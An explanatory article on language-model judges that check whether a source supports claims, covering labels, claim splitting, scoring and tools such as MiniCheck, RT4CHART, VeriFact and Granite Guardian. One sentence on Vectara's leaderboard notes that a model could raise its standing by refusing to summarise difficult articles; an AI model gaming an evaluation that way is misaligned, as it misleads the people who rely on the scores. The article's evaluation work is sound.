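# Using language models to check claims against a source: support, contradiction and honest abstention

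## What does it mean for a source to support a claim?

Much of what language models write has to be based on a source, such as the article for a summary, the shop's terms for a customer-service reply, or the patient's record for a clinical note. A model can misstate the source or add something that isn't in it, and people in the field call both errors hallucination. A common safeguard is to have a second model compare the answer with the source and flag anything the source doesn't support.

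The *source* is the material supplied for an answer, and a *claim* is a checkable statement in that answer, usually a sentence or part of one. In many products the source comes from *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), in which a search step fetches passages relevant to the user's question and the model answers from them. RAG makes an answer easier to check, but the model can still make claims that the passages don't support. Hobbs and Hinson (2026), in *GauntletScore*, give an example of an unsupported claim from their own company, which sells a checking tool. An AI-drafted message credited an attorney with an appellate decision that he had written about but never litigated. The sentence read naturally, and the message went out without anyone checking it.

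The basic step in several tasks is to take one statement and one document and decide whether the document supports the statement. *MiniCheck* (Tang, Laban and Durrett, 2024) lists the checking of summaries, of answers based on retrieved passages, and of answers that a model wrote from memory, for which someone looks up documents afterwards.

### Support and truth

Whether a source supports a claim is a separate question from whether the claim is true. Suppose a shop's chatbot, built on a language model, tells a customer that refunds arrive in five days, but the shop's written policy doesn't mention timing. The claim may well be true, since the model may have picked it up in training or guessed it from what other shops do, but it is unsupported because nobody can trace it to the policy. Now suppose the shop cut its return period from 30 days to 14 last week, and the search step fetched the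 old policy. If the chatbot answers "30 days", the retrieved policy fully supports that answer even though it is now false.

Checking whether a source supports a claim is a narrower task than checking whether the claim is true. Bouke (2026) argues in *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content* that a RAG system is supposed to answer from its passages, so the fair test is whether it did. Support is also easier to check, because it requires only the answer and the source, while checking truth requires a further authority on the facts and a reason to trust it. But a perfect support score doesn't guarantee that the source is good. If a document is outdated or mistaken, every answer that follows it faithfully will repeat its errors.

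Human annotators disagree about additions that are true but not supported by the source. For example, a summary of an article about Lyon might add that the city is in France, which the article never mentions. The addition is unsupported by the strict definition, but few readers would object and some would welcome it. Some labelling schemes give such harmless additions their own category.

### Three relations

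The usual vocabulary comes from natural language inference (NLI), an older task in language processing that also goes by the name of textual entailment. A program reads two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither, in which case the label is "neutral". With the source as the premise and the claim as the hypothesis, the three labels become three relations:

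- *Supported* (entailment): the source states the claim, or the claim follows from what the source states.
- *Contradicted* (contradiction): the source states something that cannot be true together with the claim.
- *Not addressed* (neutral): the source neither supports nor contradicts the claim.

In NLI, the working standard is that a claim "follows from" a source if a sensible reader would conclude it, which is looser than logical proof. Tang, Laban and Durrett show how hard this can be to judge, using a broadcast interview about airlines. One speaker, Lin, reports that some airlines blame weather and labour problems, which they say are outside their control. Another, Trippler, answers "Weather, I understand" and then tells the airlines to sort out their labour troubles. A model's summary said that some airlines call both factors uncontrollable "but experts disagree". That sentence contains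 four smaller facts, and one is unsupported because Trippler, the expert, does not disagree about the weather. To notice this, a checker has to combine remarks by two speakers and recognise "Weather, I understand" as a concession.

How much inference to allow is therefore a choice that varies with the task. The checkers in *MiniCheck* have to count a claim as supported even when it follows only from several sentences combined. Vectara, a company that publicly compares how faithfully models summarise, gives its models a stricter instruction: "Do not infer. Do not use your internal knowledge." A model could break this instruction by drawing a conclusion that would count as supported in *MiniCheck*.

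### A worked example

Suppose a shop's return policy reads, in full, "Items may be returned within 30 days. Shipping fees are not refunded." A customer asks about returns, and a model answers in four sentences.

| Sentence in the answer | Relation to the source | Two-way label |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The shop accepts returns for 30 days. | Supported | Supported |
| 2. The shop refunds shipping fees. | Contradicted | Unsupported |
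| 3. Refunds arrive in five days. | Not addressed | Unsupported |
| 4. The policy does not say whether sale items are covered. | A correct statement about the source itself | Depends on the judge's rules |

The first three sentences are about the shop, and we can look for a passage in the policy that supports or contradicts each one. Sentence 1 restates the policy's first sentence. Sentence 2 and the policy's second sentence cannot both be true. No passage supports or contradicts sentence 3.

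Sentence 4 is about the policy, and it is correct because the policy doesn't mention sale items. No single passage can prove this, so one has to read the whole source. A checker that looks for a passage stating the claim won't find one, and may give sentence 4 the same label as sentence 3. But sentence 3 invents a detail that the policy leaves out, while sentence 4 reports that a detail is missing. The claim "sale items are covered" would get the label "not addressed", which is what sentence 4 tells the customer.

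Such a statement is an *honest abstention*, meaning a correct statement that the source does not settle a question. If the model had written that the policy does not specify whether the shop refunds shipping fees, it would have been wrong. That question is *answerable*, meaning that the source contains enough to answer it, and declining to answer it is an *unnecessary abstention*. Both kinds of abstention can have the same form, so a checker has to go back to the source to tell them apart.

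Shops often exempt sale goods, and this policy neither explicitly includes nor exempts them, so the better reading is the cautious one, that the policy leaves the question open. "Items" could also mean all items, including sale goods, in which case the policy does settle the question and sentence 4 is an unnecessary abstention. Whether a score should reward, ignore or penalise sentence 4 is a separate decision.

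### Why many checkers use two labels

Many checkers merge "contradicted" and "not addressed" into one label, *unsupported*. In *MiniCheck* the definition is a function of a document *D* and a claim *c*,

M(D, c) ∈ {0, 1},

where 1 means supported and 0 means unsupported. Tang, Laban and Durrett drop the separate class for contradictions because contradictions are rare in their benchmark, a collection of claims with human labels. They carried the merger into training as well: when they used examples from ANLI, an NLI dataset with three labels, they turned both "contradiction" and "neutral" into "unsupported".

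Two labels may be enough for a tool that only decides whether to let a sentence through, since neither sentence 2 nor sentence 3 of the refund answer should reach the customer. With two labels, annotators also avoid some hard decisions, such as whether Trippler's concession in the airline example contradicts the claim that experts disagree about the weather or merely fails to support it.

But the merger discards information that a person fixing the answer would want. Sentence 2 needs a correction, which the policy supplies, while sentence 3 needs to be deleted or supported by another source. Some datasets keep the distinction. According to Bouke, RAGTruth, a collection of RAG answers with human annotations, has one label for "evident conflict" with the evidence and another for "baseless information".

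When there are several documents, *MiniCheck* takes the highest verdict across them, so a claim counts as supported if at least one document supports it. If the search step fetched both the old return policy and the new one, "30 days" would pass because the old policy supports it, and the result would not show the conflict with the new one.

### Judges and how to score them

A *judge* is a language model that returns a verdict on a claim or on a whole answer. Some judges are general models that follow a written instruction (a prompt), while others are fine-tuned, meaning they have had extra training on labelled examples. A *guard model* screens what goes into or comes out of another model. The guard models relevant here, such as IBM's Granite Guardian, flag answers that the source does not support. Specialised models exist in large part because checking even a short text can take many comparisons.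 *MiniCheck* gives the example of biographies of 110 to 150 words that contain 26 to 41 separate facts, so checking every fact in one biography against five documents takes 130 to 205 comparisons.

An answer has *groundedness*, which many tools call faithfulness, if the source supports all of its claims. The refund answer lacks it because of sentences 2 and 3, however good the rest is.

To find out how good a judge is, researchers compare its verdicts with human labels. A set of real counts shows how the usual measures work. Hobbs and Hinson ran their system, GauntletScore, on 558 summaries of news articles, of which human annotators had marked 501 as supported and 57 as unsupported. Their published rates imply these counts:

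| Human label | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 476 | 25 | 501 |
| Unsupported | 24 | 33 | 57 |

The *keep rate* is the share of supported claims that the judge accepts, here 476 out of 501, or 95.0 per cent. The *catch rate* is the share of unsupported claims that it rejects, here 33 out of 57, or 57.9 per cent. Statisticians call these the true-positive and true-negative rates. *Balanced accuracy* is the mean of the two, here 76.5 per cent.

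Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, would be misleading on data like these. GauntletScore got 509 of the 558 verdicts right, or 91.2 per cent, but a judge that accepted every summary would score 89.8 per cent. Balanced accuracy gives that judge 50 per cent, the same as a coin toss. One of the three models that GauntletScore combines, used alone, also got 509 verdicts right, keeping 488 supported summaries and catching 21 unsupported ones. But it accepted 36 of the 57 unsupported summaries, while the combined system accepted 24. Balanced accuracy is 67.1 per cent for the single model and 76.5 per cent for the combined system.

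Balanced accuracy does not show whether a judge is more prone to reject supported claims or to accept unsupported ones. On a sample of 2,992 claims from eleven datasets, Hobbs and Hinson found that GauntletScore kept 82.5 per cent of supported claims and caught 77.5 per cent of unsupported ones, while another of its component models, used alone, kept 79.7 and caught 79.5. The balanced accuracies are almost the same (80.0 and 79.6), but the second judge is stricter. Balanced accuracy also does not show how many of a judge's rejections are false alarms. In the table above, the judge rejected 58 summaries, 25 of them wrongly. The score is also imprecise when the sample is small. With only 57 unsupported summaries, the 95 per cent interval around the score of 76.5 runs from 69.8 to 83.0.

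### How often models add or distort

The best-known regularly updated leaderboard of hallucination rates comes from Vectara, which sells RAG software and has published it since 2023. In the current version, each model summarises more than 7,700 articles on subjects such as law, medicine, finance and sport, some as long as 32,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Vectara's own detection model, HHEM, then scores each summary between 0 and 1. The published hallucination rate is the percentage of summaries that score below 0.5.

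Hobbs and Hinson report that, in the table of 22 October 2026, the newest listed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI had rates between 6.5 and 19.2 per cent. Newer models did not reliably have lower rates. GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in April 2025, had a rate of 5.6 per cent, lower than all four. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had a rate of 12.1 per cent, compared with 7.0 per cent for the older Gemini 2.5 Pro.

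These rates are shares of summaries, so a rate of 10 per cent means that HHEM flagged one summary in ten. The share of individual claims at fault could be far smaller. The rates also depend on the articles being summarised. They rose for all models when Vectara moved to its current, harder set, and they are higher for long and technical articles than for short and simple ones. Vectara excludes refusals from the rate and publishes a separate answer rate, because a model could otherwise improve its standing by refusing to summarise difficult articles.

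Most important, a judge produced the numbers, and a judge's errors feed straight into them. If *p* is the true share of unfaithful summaries, *k* the judge's keep rate and *c* its catch rate, both measured here on whole summaries, the share it flags is

p × c + (1 − p) × (1 − k).

Suppose a judge correctly passes 95 per cent of faithful summaries and flags 60 per cent of unfaithful ones. A model that never departs from its source would still have a measured rate of 5 per cent unfaithful summaries. A model with a true rate of 5 per cent would measure 7.75 per cent, and one with a true rate of 15 per cent would measure 13.25 per cent, so a real gap of 10 points would shrink to 5.5. If the judge were also harder on one model's writing style than on another's, it could rank the models in the wrong order. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, by Vectara researchers,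 cites limitations in existing detection methods as the reason for building a second judge, FaithJudge, which draws on a pool of human-annotated hallucinations. The October figures are good evidence that unfaithful summaries remain common enough to matter, but much weaker evidence of the exact rate for any one model.

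## How does a judge get from an answer and a source to a verdict?

The simplest method is to give a judge the whole source and the whole answer and ask for one verdict. Many tools instead split the answer into claims, rewrite each claim so that it makes sense alone, choose the passages to compare it with, ask a model for a verdict on each claim, and combine the verdicts.

Ragas' *Faithfulness*, a documentation page for an open-source toolkit that tests RAG systems, gives the example of an answer that places Albert Einstein's birth in Germany on 20 March 1879. The source describes him as a German-born physicist, born on 14 March 1879. A language model splits the answer into one claim about the country and one about the date, then decides whether each follows from the source. Only the claim about the country does, so the score is 1/2. A single verdict on the whole answer would have been "unsupported",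 without showing that only the date was wrong.

### Splitting the answer into claims

A sentence can hold several facts, and a reader who recognises most of them may miss the one that is wrong. *MiniCheck* includes an example of this from an airline interview. In the model's summary, some airlines call weather and labour problems uncontrollable "but experts disagree". This summary contains four *atomic facts*, the smallest statements that one can check separately.

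| Atomic fact | Does the interview support it? |
|---|---|
| Some airlines call the weather uncontrollable. | Yes, Lin reports this |
| Some airlines call labour problems uncontrollable. | Yes, Lin reports this |
| Experts disagree about the weather. | No, Trippler accepts that excuse |
| Experts disagree about labour problems. | Yes, Trippler thinks airlines control them |

The sentence reads well because the word "disagree" covers both factors. The mistake is easy to see only when someone writes the part about the weather as a separate statement.

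A prompted language model usually splits the answer into claims. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RT4CHART*, had a model split an answer one sentence at a time and keep every negation, quantity, date and expression of doubt, since dropping one could change the claim. They did not give the model the source, so the source could not influence how it worded the claims.

Developers of these tools haven't agreed on how much an atomic fact should contain. *Molecular Facts* (Gunjal and Durrett, 2024) cites a comparison in which one splitting method found an average of 20.2 facts per biography and another found 32.9. The way an answer is split affects its score. If a splitter separated the day of Einstein's birth from the year, the answer above would score 2/3 instead of 1/2, even though its wording hadn't changed.

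Models that split an answer into claims rarely misstate ordinary prose. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two authors read 410 claims that a model had extracted from 15 responses. One claim misstated the response, and 13 others were correct but made no sense without the surrounding text. Medical notes are harder to split. *FactEHR*, which covers 2,168 clinical notes, found that Gemini extracted relevant and correct facts, while Llama-3 extracted fewer facts and did so less consistently.

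*VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a bad split. A summary of a hospital stay listed several tests, including a heart ultrasound, and then several conditions for which the tests had found no evidence, including an infection around the eyes. The splitter paired these two and produced the nonsensical claim that the heart ultrasound showed no eye infection. In the airline sentence, pairing "disagree" with each factor was correct. The two sentences have similar grammar, so a splitter needs some knowledge of the subject to treat them differently.

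Splitting can also lose the connection between facts. In another summary from Chung and colleagues, one claim was that doctors intubated the patient because of worsening septic shock. The record showed that they did it for a procedure, and the judge rejected the claim. If the splitter had separated the intubation from the septic shock, both halves could have passed. For *Decomposition Dilemmas*, Hu, Long and Wang (2024) read cases where splitting had turned a right verdict into a wrong one. The errors they found were lost connections like this one, missing details, vague references, needless fragments and changes of meaning. Two popular splitters tended towards different errors. Given an answer about the Su-57 fighter jet, FActScore's splitter produced "One factor is its performance in combat situations", which no longer mentions what the factor affects. VeriScore's splitter dropped the sentence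 about those factors.

### Making each claim readable alone

A judge can't check a claim such as "she won a medal" if nothing shows who "she" is. Rewriting a claim so that it stands alone is called *decontextualisation*, and replacing the pronoun with a name is not always enough. Gunjal and Durrett use an answer that says Ann Jansson, a Swedish footballer, won a medal at the 1986 European Athletics Championships. If the claim identifies her only by name, a document about a different Ann Jansson may appear to support it.

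Too much detail causes the opposite problem. If the rewritten claim includes the footballer's birth date and club, a document has to confirm those as well, and few will. Gunjal and Durrett therefore set two criteria. *Decontextuality* means that the claim, read alone, has the same meaning as it had in the answer. *Minimality* means that, among the set *M* of rewritings that achieve this, one picks the rewriting that the most documents would support:

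m* = argmax |E(m)| over all m in M,

where E(m) is the set of documents that fully support *m*. They call the result a *molecular fact*. For Jansson, adding "the Swedish footballer" is about right.

They tested this on 726 claims from biographies of people who share a name with someone else. A verdict counted as correct only if it matched the human label and rested on a document about the right person. Accuracy was 68.7 per cent for atomic facts and 74.7 per cent for molecular facts. A simpler rewriting prompt reached 76.2 per cent but often added unnecessary detail. In a hand check of only 25 claims, 56 per cent of its rewritings did so, compared with 24 per cent of the molecular facts. Accuracy on unsupported claims was low with every method, though molecular facts raised it from 22.4 per cent to 38.8 per cent.

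Unnecessary detail can also hide where an error lies. In a second experiment, Gunjal and Durrett generated documents that supported the original claim but left out a detail added in rewriting. For example, the rewriting turned "The album was released in 2018" into a sentence that also described the album as a compilation. A document that gives the date but doesn't mention a compilation supports only the original claim. Depending on the rewriting prompt, 1.7 to 9.6 per cent of all claims lost their support because of an unnecessary detail.

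In *MiniCheck*, by contrast, decontextualisation changed between 11 and 57 per cent of the claims, depending on the dataset, but did not raise any checker's average accuracy. The two results are compatible because the biographies were chosen for their confusing names, whereas the *MiniCheck* datasets already pair each claim with relevant documents, so a judge can usually guess who "she" is. Decontextualisation matters more when the claim also serves as the search query, because a search for "she won a medal" won't find the right page.

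### Choosing the passages and asking for a verdict

A hospital record may run to hundreds of notes, which may not fit into a prompt. VeriFact, which checks summaries of hospital stays, uses a Llama 3.1 70B model to break the summary into claims and the patient's notes into facts, and stores the facts in a searchable database. For each claim, it retrieves up to 50 facts, each with the type and time of the note it came from. The same Llama model then labels the claim "supported", "not supported" or "not addressed" and gives a reason. "Not supported" covers both claims that the record contradicts and claims that it supports only in part.

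To test the system, Chung and colleagues had 25 clinicians label 13,290 statements from summaries about 100 patients. Three clinicians labelled each statement. The majority label became the consensus, and statements on which all three differed went to further review. The table shows the results for the model-written summaries.

| Unit | Agreement between clinicians | Best agreement of VeriFact with the consensus |
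|---|---|---|
| Atomic claims | 88.5% | 88.8% |
| Sentences | 84.7% | 92.7% |

Chung and colleagues conclude that VeriFact may check facts better than the average clinician, but the two columns measure different things. Two people who each make occasional mistakes agree with each other less often than either agrees with the correct label. If two clinicians each pick the right one of two labels 94 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are independent, they agree in only 0.94² + 0.06² ≈ 89 per cent of cases. By this estimate, a single clinician would beat VeriFact on atomic claims and roughly equal it on sentences. VeriFact's performance is still good for a general model with no medical fine-tuning.

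The number of retrieved facts mattered more than any other setting, and agreement was still rising at 50, the most the hardware allowed. This may explain why VeriFact did better with sentences, although the clinicians agreed more on atomic claims. When VeriFact worked with sentences, it also stored the record as sentences, and 50 sentences held about twice as much information as 50 atomic facts. On summaries written by doctors, agreement was only about 79 per cent, even with the two negative labels merged. The doctors had drawn on conversations and on notes from other wards that were missing from the supplied record.

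RT4CHART checks claims against a long source in two passes. It first cuts the source into overlapping chunks, by default 25 sentences long with an overlap of 10, and a judge compares each claim with each chunk. A fixed rule then gives the claim a provisional label: contradicted if any chunk contradicts it, otherwise supported if any chunk supports it, otherwise "baseless", which corresponds to "not addressed". In the second pass, the judge reads the full source, with any chunk that seemed to support or contradict the claim as a hint, and gives the final label.

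Yu and colleagues illustrate the need for the second reading with a policy on free trials. An answer states that verified new users can extend the trial once, by seven days. One sentence of the policy limits the extension to free trials, another limits it to new users who verify their identity, and a third, further down, sets the length at seven days. If the judge reads the policy in two-sentence chunks, no chunk contains all three details, so the claim looks baseless. The judge finds the support only when it reads the whole policy.

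Judges also differ in what they return. The *MiniCheck* models produce a number between 0 and 1, and anything above 0.5 counts as supported. In RT4CHART, the judge returns a label and the source sentences that justify it, but a "baseless" verdict must come with no sentences.

### Combining the verdicts

The Ragas score for an answer is

faithfulness = (number of supported claims) / (number of all claims).

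The policy supports one of the first three sentences of the refund answer, contradicts one and doesn't address one, so they would score 1/3. DeepEvalEx, a smaller tool, also has a faithfulness score, but the formula in its documentation, *Faithfulness Metric*, also counts a claim as faithful if the source doesn't mention it, so the same three sentences would score 2/3. A team that compares faithfulness scores from two tools has to look up which formula each uses.

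The *MiniCheck* rule that one supporting document is enough amounts to taking the maximum of the verdicts M(D, c), each of which is 1 or 0:

S(c) = max over j of M(D_j, c).

For a compound claim with parts a_1 to a_n, the rule is that all parts must hold:

M(D, c) = min over k of M(D, a_k).

The four parts of the airline sentence have verdicts 1, 1, 0 and 1. The minimum is 0, so the sentence is unsupported, even though 3/4 of its parts are supported.

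The order of the two operations can change the result. Suppose a claim combines the shop's return period, given in one document, with its rule on shipping fees, given in another. The claim fails if a single document has to support every part, as in *MiniCheck*, but passes if different documents can support different parts. Taking the maximum also lets "30 days" pass when the search has fetched both return policies. Under RT4CHART's provisional rule, a contradiction outweighs support, so the "30 days" claim would count as contradicted unless the second reading overturned that verdict. However, Yu and colleagues report that their system sometimes flags faithful answers when the source is inconsistent.

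Both rules increase a judge's error rate. Suppose a judge correctly accepts 95 per cent of supported claims and its errors are independent. A compound claim with four supported parts then passes only 0.95⁴ ≈ 81 per cent of the time. Under a rule like RT4CHART's, which flags an answer if any claim fails, an answer with 20 supported claims avoids a false alarm only 36 per cent of the time. Taking the maximum across documents makes the judge accept more unsupported claims. If it wrongly sees support in 5 per cent of irrelevant documents, an unsupported claim compared with five of them passes 23 per cent of the time.

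For this reason Hu and colleagues replaced the minimum with the harmonic mean of the part scores, which is *n* divided by the sum of 1/*s* over the *n* scores *s*. One low score lowers this mean sharply but does not always decide the outcome. If three parts of the airline sentence scored 0.95 and the unsupported one scored 0.1, the harmonic mean would be 0.30 and the sentence would fail. If the unsupported part scored 0.3 instead, the mean would be 0.62 and the sentence would pass.

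### Does splitting make the verdict more accurate?

Splitting claims into atomic facts made little difference to accuracy on the *MiniCheck* benchmark. It raised GPT-4's balanced accuracy from 75.3 to 75.6 per cent and lowered that of the best *MiniCheck* model from 74.7 to 73.3. Two older checkers gained about a point each, and another lost three. Splitting also required two to four times as many checks, since a claim typically had two to four atomic facts. Tang, Laban and Durrett, who trained their models to check several facts within one sentence, advise against splitting until it clearly improves accuracy.

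Hu and colleagues found larger effects in both directions. On short claims from Wikipedia, splitting with the FActScore method raised the balanced accuracy of AlignScore, a weaker checker, from 54.8 to 56.9 per cent, and cut that of a larger *MiniCheck* model from 80.0 to 71.1. They explain this as a trade-off:

change = A(k_d) × (1 − E) − A(k_o) × (1 − e).

Here A(k_o) is the judge's accuracy on the original claim and A(k_d) is its accuracy on the simpler parts. *E* is the error that splitting and repeated searching introduce, and *e* is the error of a single search. Suppose *E* is 0.15 and *e* is 0.05. A weak judge whose accuracy rises from 0.70 to 0.85 on the simpler parts gains about 6 points overall, while a strong judge whose accuracy rises from 0.88 to 0.92 loses about 5.

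Hu and colleagues did not measure *E* or *e*, so the formula describes the trade-off but does not predict its size. Their pipeline also ran a new search for every part, which added noise. A fixed source removes most of that noise, which fits the much smaller effects in *MiniCheck*. In another test, they joined up to nine sentences and had GPT-4o split the text into a set number of parts. Results were best when there were no more parts than sentences, so splitting single sentences helped little. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) likewise reports that judges did not do best on claims of the size their splitter produced.

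Another explanation is that splitting helps only if each part comes with its own evidence. Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, tested this on Twitter rumours for which people had labelled each part and marked the relevant passages in news articles. They scored the verdicts by F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged items that deserve the flag) and recall (the share of items deserving a flag that get one), averaged over true and false rumours. F1 was 0.564 without splitting and 0.627 with the parts, their human labels and a matching passage for each. When every part came with all the evidence instead, F1 was 0.587, and the difference from 0.564 could be due to chance.

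Akhter and colleagues conclude that matching the evidence is the bottleneck, but their gain depended on human labels that told the model which parts were true. When they removed the labels and kept the matched passages, F1 fell to 0.549, below the result without splitting. A working system has to determine which parts are true without those labels.

RT4CHART shows most clearly what splitting is good for. On 408 answers from RAGTruth++, a version of RAGTruth with more complete annotations, the full system flagged unfaithful answers with an F1 of 0.776. Without the second reading of the full source, it scored 0.740. A single direct prompt to the same model, GPT-4o mini, with no splitting, scored 0.727. Repeated runs of the full system varied by about 0.014, so the 0.013 gain from splitting and chunking alone was within the usual variation between runs. The full system had a much larger advantage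 in marking the faulty words, with an F1 of 0.404 compared with 0.081 for the direct prompt.

### Whole answers, claims and spans

A verdict on the whole answer is enough to hold the answer back, ask the model for another, or compare two models over thousands of answers. It also takes the least computation, often a single call. On RAGTruth++, Vectara's HHEM, which returns one score per answer, raised no false alarms but caught 26.9 per cent of the unfaithful answers. RT4CHART caught 71.8 per cent, and 84.5 per cent of the answers it flagged were unfaithful.

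Verdicts on single claims let an editor repair the answer. With the refund answer, the editor would learn that sentences 2 and 3 are at fault and could keep sentence 1. If the judge also returns its evidence, the editor sees the policy's line on shipping fees next to sentence 2 and nothing next to sentence 3. Tang, Laban and Durrett recommend splitting sentences into claims for this purpose, even though it did not improve their models' accuracy, because the models do not show which part of a sentence failed.

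A span-level verdict marks the exact stretch of text that is wrong, so a reviewer can go straight to it. Current tools do this poorly. Yu and colleagues compared their system with LettuceDetect, a small model trained to mark unsupported words, on 2,675 answers whose labels they had revised.

| Tool | Share of marked text that was wrong | Share of wrong text that was marked |
|---|---|---|
| RT4CHART | 39.9% | 58.6% |
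| LettuceDetect | 72.7% | 29.4% |

RT4CHART, which costs about one US cent per answer, often marks a whole sentence when only a few words are wrong. A reviewer who will reread the sentence anyway can tolerate this, but a program that deleted everything the tool marked would remove more correct text than incorrect text. If the program used LettuceDetect instead, it would delete less correct text but leave most of the errors in place.

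## How are specialised checking models built, and what do they return?

Checking one short biography against five documents can take more than 200 comparisons. In 2024, GPT-4, then among the strongest models, cost nearly one US cent per comparison, so checking the biography would cost between one and two dollars. Tang, Laban and Durrett reported that checking the roughly 13,000 claims in their benchmark, LLM-AggreFact, cost $107 with GPT-4 and 24 cents with a small model on a rented graphics processor.

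But a small model needs many training examples, and few suitable ones existed. Examples in general NLI datasets are simpler than real model output, and labelling real errors by hand is too slow to produce many. Tang, Laban and Durrett therefore used GPT-4 to generate examples in two ways.

### From a claim to a document

The claim-to-document method starts with a human-written claim and builds a document around it. The claim might be, for example, "The café opened in 1998 and belongs to a former teacher."

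1. GPT-3.5 splits the claim into atomic facts, here the opening date and the owner's former job.
2. For each fact, GPT-4 writes two sentences that support it only in combination. For the date, these could be "The café opened in the same year as the town library" and "The town library opened in 1998". For the owner, they could be "Maria Holt owns the café" and "Holt taught at the primary school until 2005".
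3. GPT-4 writes a document that conveys all four sentences in its own words but doesn't state the conclusions. This document supports the claim.
4. GPT-4 writes further documents, each time leaving out one sentence. Without the library's date, a reader can't tell when the café opened, so the document no longer supports the claim.
5. The facts go back together in every possible combination, and each combination becomes a claim with its own label for each document.

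Leaving out a sentence doesn't always remove the support, because another sentence may imply the same fact. GPT-4 therefore checks whether the remaining sentence of the pair, together with the claim's other facts, still supports that fact. If it does, the new document can't be used as a negative example. GPT-4 checks these few sentences rather than the whole document because it judges short texts more accurately.

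| Information in the document | "The café opened in 1998" | "A former teacher owns the café" | Both facts in one claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four sentences | Supported | Supported | Supported |
| Library's opening date missing | Unsupported | Supported | Unsupported |
| Holt's teaching career missing | Supported | Unsupported | Unsupported |

Leaving out the other sentence of either pair has the same effect, so this claim yields up to five documents and 15 labelled examples, 7 supported and 8 unsupported. In general, a claim with *n* facts yields 2ⁿ − 1 claims and up to 2*n* + 1 documents, so four facts yield up to 135 examples.

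Every claim in the table appears with both labels, although the documents share a subject, names and much of their vocabulary. A model that accepted any claim sharing enough words with the document would accept all 15 examples and get 8 wrong. To do better, it has to detect whether the document supplies both halves of the reasoning. It can't just learn to reject incomplete documents, because each one supports one claim and fails to support another. One missing fact changes the label of the combined claim, so the model also has to check every part of a sentence. Tang, Laban and Durrett compare the effect to that of contrast sets, groups of examples in which small edits change the correct answer.

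### From a document to a claim

The document-to-claim method starts with text that people wrote, because documents that GPT-4 builds from a few prepared sentences don't read much like news articles or meeting transcripts. The method cuts a document into three chunks of about equal length, and GPT-4 summarises each chunk in one sentence. Tang, Laban and Durrett assume that each chunk supports its summary, since models rarely make mistakes when summarising such short texts.

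The next step removes one sentence at a time from the chunk. After each removal, a model checks which of the summary's atomic facts the remaining text still supports, and its verdicts determine the labels of the combined claims. As before, this produces nearly identical documents with different labels, but here a human wrote the text.

The method also pairs each summary with the other two chunks of the same document. Writers often repeat important information in different words, so a chunk may support part of a summary that GPT-4 wrote from another chunk. These pairs are harder to judge because the match is indirect.

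Labels from this method depend more on the model that does the checking. GPT-4 wrote the sentences in the café example to contain particular facts, so we know which sentence contains which fact. We don't know this in advance for a real article, so if the model misjudges whether the remaining text supports the claim, the small checker is trained on a wrong label. The method also produced a higher share of unsupported examples, 65 per cent compared with 42 per cent for claim-to-document.

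### What the training data achieved in 2024

The two methods together produced about 14,000 examples. Tang, Laban and Durrett added 21,000 from the NLI dataset ANLI, chosen because earlier models had got them wrong, and fine-tuned several small models. The best was a version of Google's Flan-T5 with 770 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). Its balanced accuracy was within a point of GPT-4's at less than a four-hundredth of the cost, though the models and prices in that comparison are now out of date.

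Other results from *MiniCheck* show more clearly that the training data made the difference. AlignScore, an older checker trained on 4.7 million examples, had a balanced accuracy of 70.4 per cent. Training it further on only the 14,000 synthetic examples raised this to 72.7. The best *MiniCheck* model scored 74.7, while a Flan-T5 model of the same size trained only on ANLI scored 61.4. Size alone didn't help much, since a model with 11 billion parameters, trained on 1.7 million NLI examples, scored 61.0.

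*MiniCheck* returns a score without an explanation. Most checkers of this kind give scores close to 0 or 1, so a small change to the usual cut-off of 0.5 affects few verdicts. *MiniCheck*'s training data was entirely in English, and the benchmark doesn't test claims whose evidence is spread across several documents.

### Granite Guardian

IBM's Granite Guardian is larger and has a wider range of uses. In *Granite Guardian*, Padhi, Nagireddy and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned two of IBM's general language models, with 2 and 8 billion parameters, to detect ten kinds of risk, from violent content to answers that a source doesn't support. The prompt contains the text to check and the definition of one risk, and ends with a question about whether that risk is present. Developers can replace the definition with their own.

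An answer fails on groundedness if it "includes claims or facts not supported by or contradicted by the provided context". The model returns "Yes" if the answer fails and "No" if it doesn't. In the return-policy example, either the invented refund time or the false statement about shipping fees would be enough for a "Yes", and the model would return the same single "Yes" for the whole answer in both cases.

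*MiniCheck* makes most of its negative examples by changing the document, but Padhi and colleagues change the answer instead. They started with two datasets of questions, each paired with a passage and a correct answer, and had a language model write a plausible wrong answer from the same passage. For example, one passage describes Peggy Seeger as an American folk singer who has lived in Britain for more than 30 years, and the wrong answer to a question about her nationality is "British". Such wrong answers tend to conflict with the passage. The training data also included two NLI datasets, MNLI and SNLI, whose neutral pairs can supply claims that a text doesn't address.

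To get a probability as well as a verdict, Padhi and colleagues use the fact that a language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. They take the 20 likeliest candidates for the first token of the verdict and add up the probabilities of all those that contain "yes", in upper or lower case. They do the same for "no". If the totals are *Y* and *N*, the probability of a groundedness failure is

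P(failure) = Y / (Y + N).

Suppose the model gives "No" a probability of 0.35, "Yes" 0.30 and "yes" 0.25, with the remaining 0.10 on irrelevant tokens. Then *Y* is 0.55, *N* is 0.35, and the probability of a failure is 0.55/0.90 ≈ 0.61. But the printed verdict would be "No", because that is the most likely single token. In a close case like this, a developer who relies on the verdict would let through an answer that a probability threshold of 0.5 would stop.

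Later versions have a "thinking" mode, in which the model writes out its reasoning before the verdict. IBM's documentation for version 3.3 shows this with a source about *Eat*, an Andy Warhol film from 1964. According to the source, Jonas Mekas, who was born on 24 December 1922, first showed the film on 16 July 1964. The answer being checked gives his date of birth as the date of that first showing. Every name and date in the answer appears in the source, so a search for unfamiliar words would miss the error.

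Granite Guardian first quotes the relevant sentences. It then explains that the source gives a different date for the showing and that the date in the answer is Mekas's date of birth. Finally, it marks "on December 24, 1922" as the error span and returns the verdict "yes". The explanation shows that the source conflicts with the answer, but the verdict would be the same if the source had never mentioned the date of the showing. A program that needs to distinguish a contradiction from missing information would have to extract that difference from the explanation.

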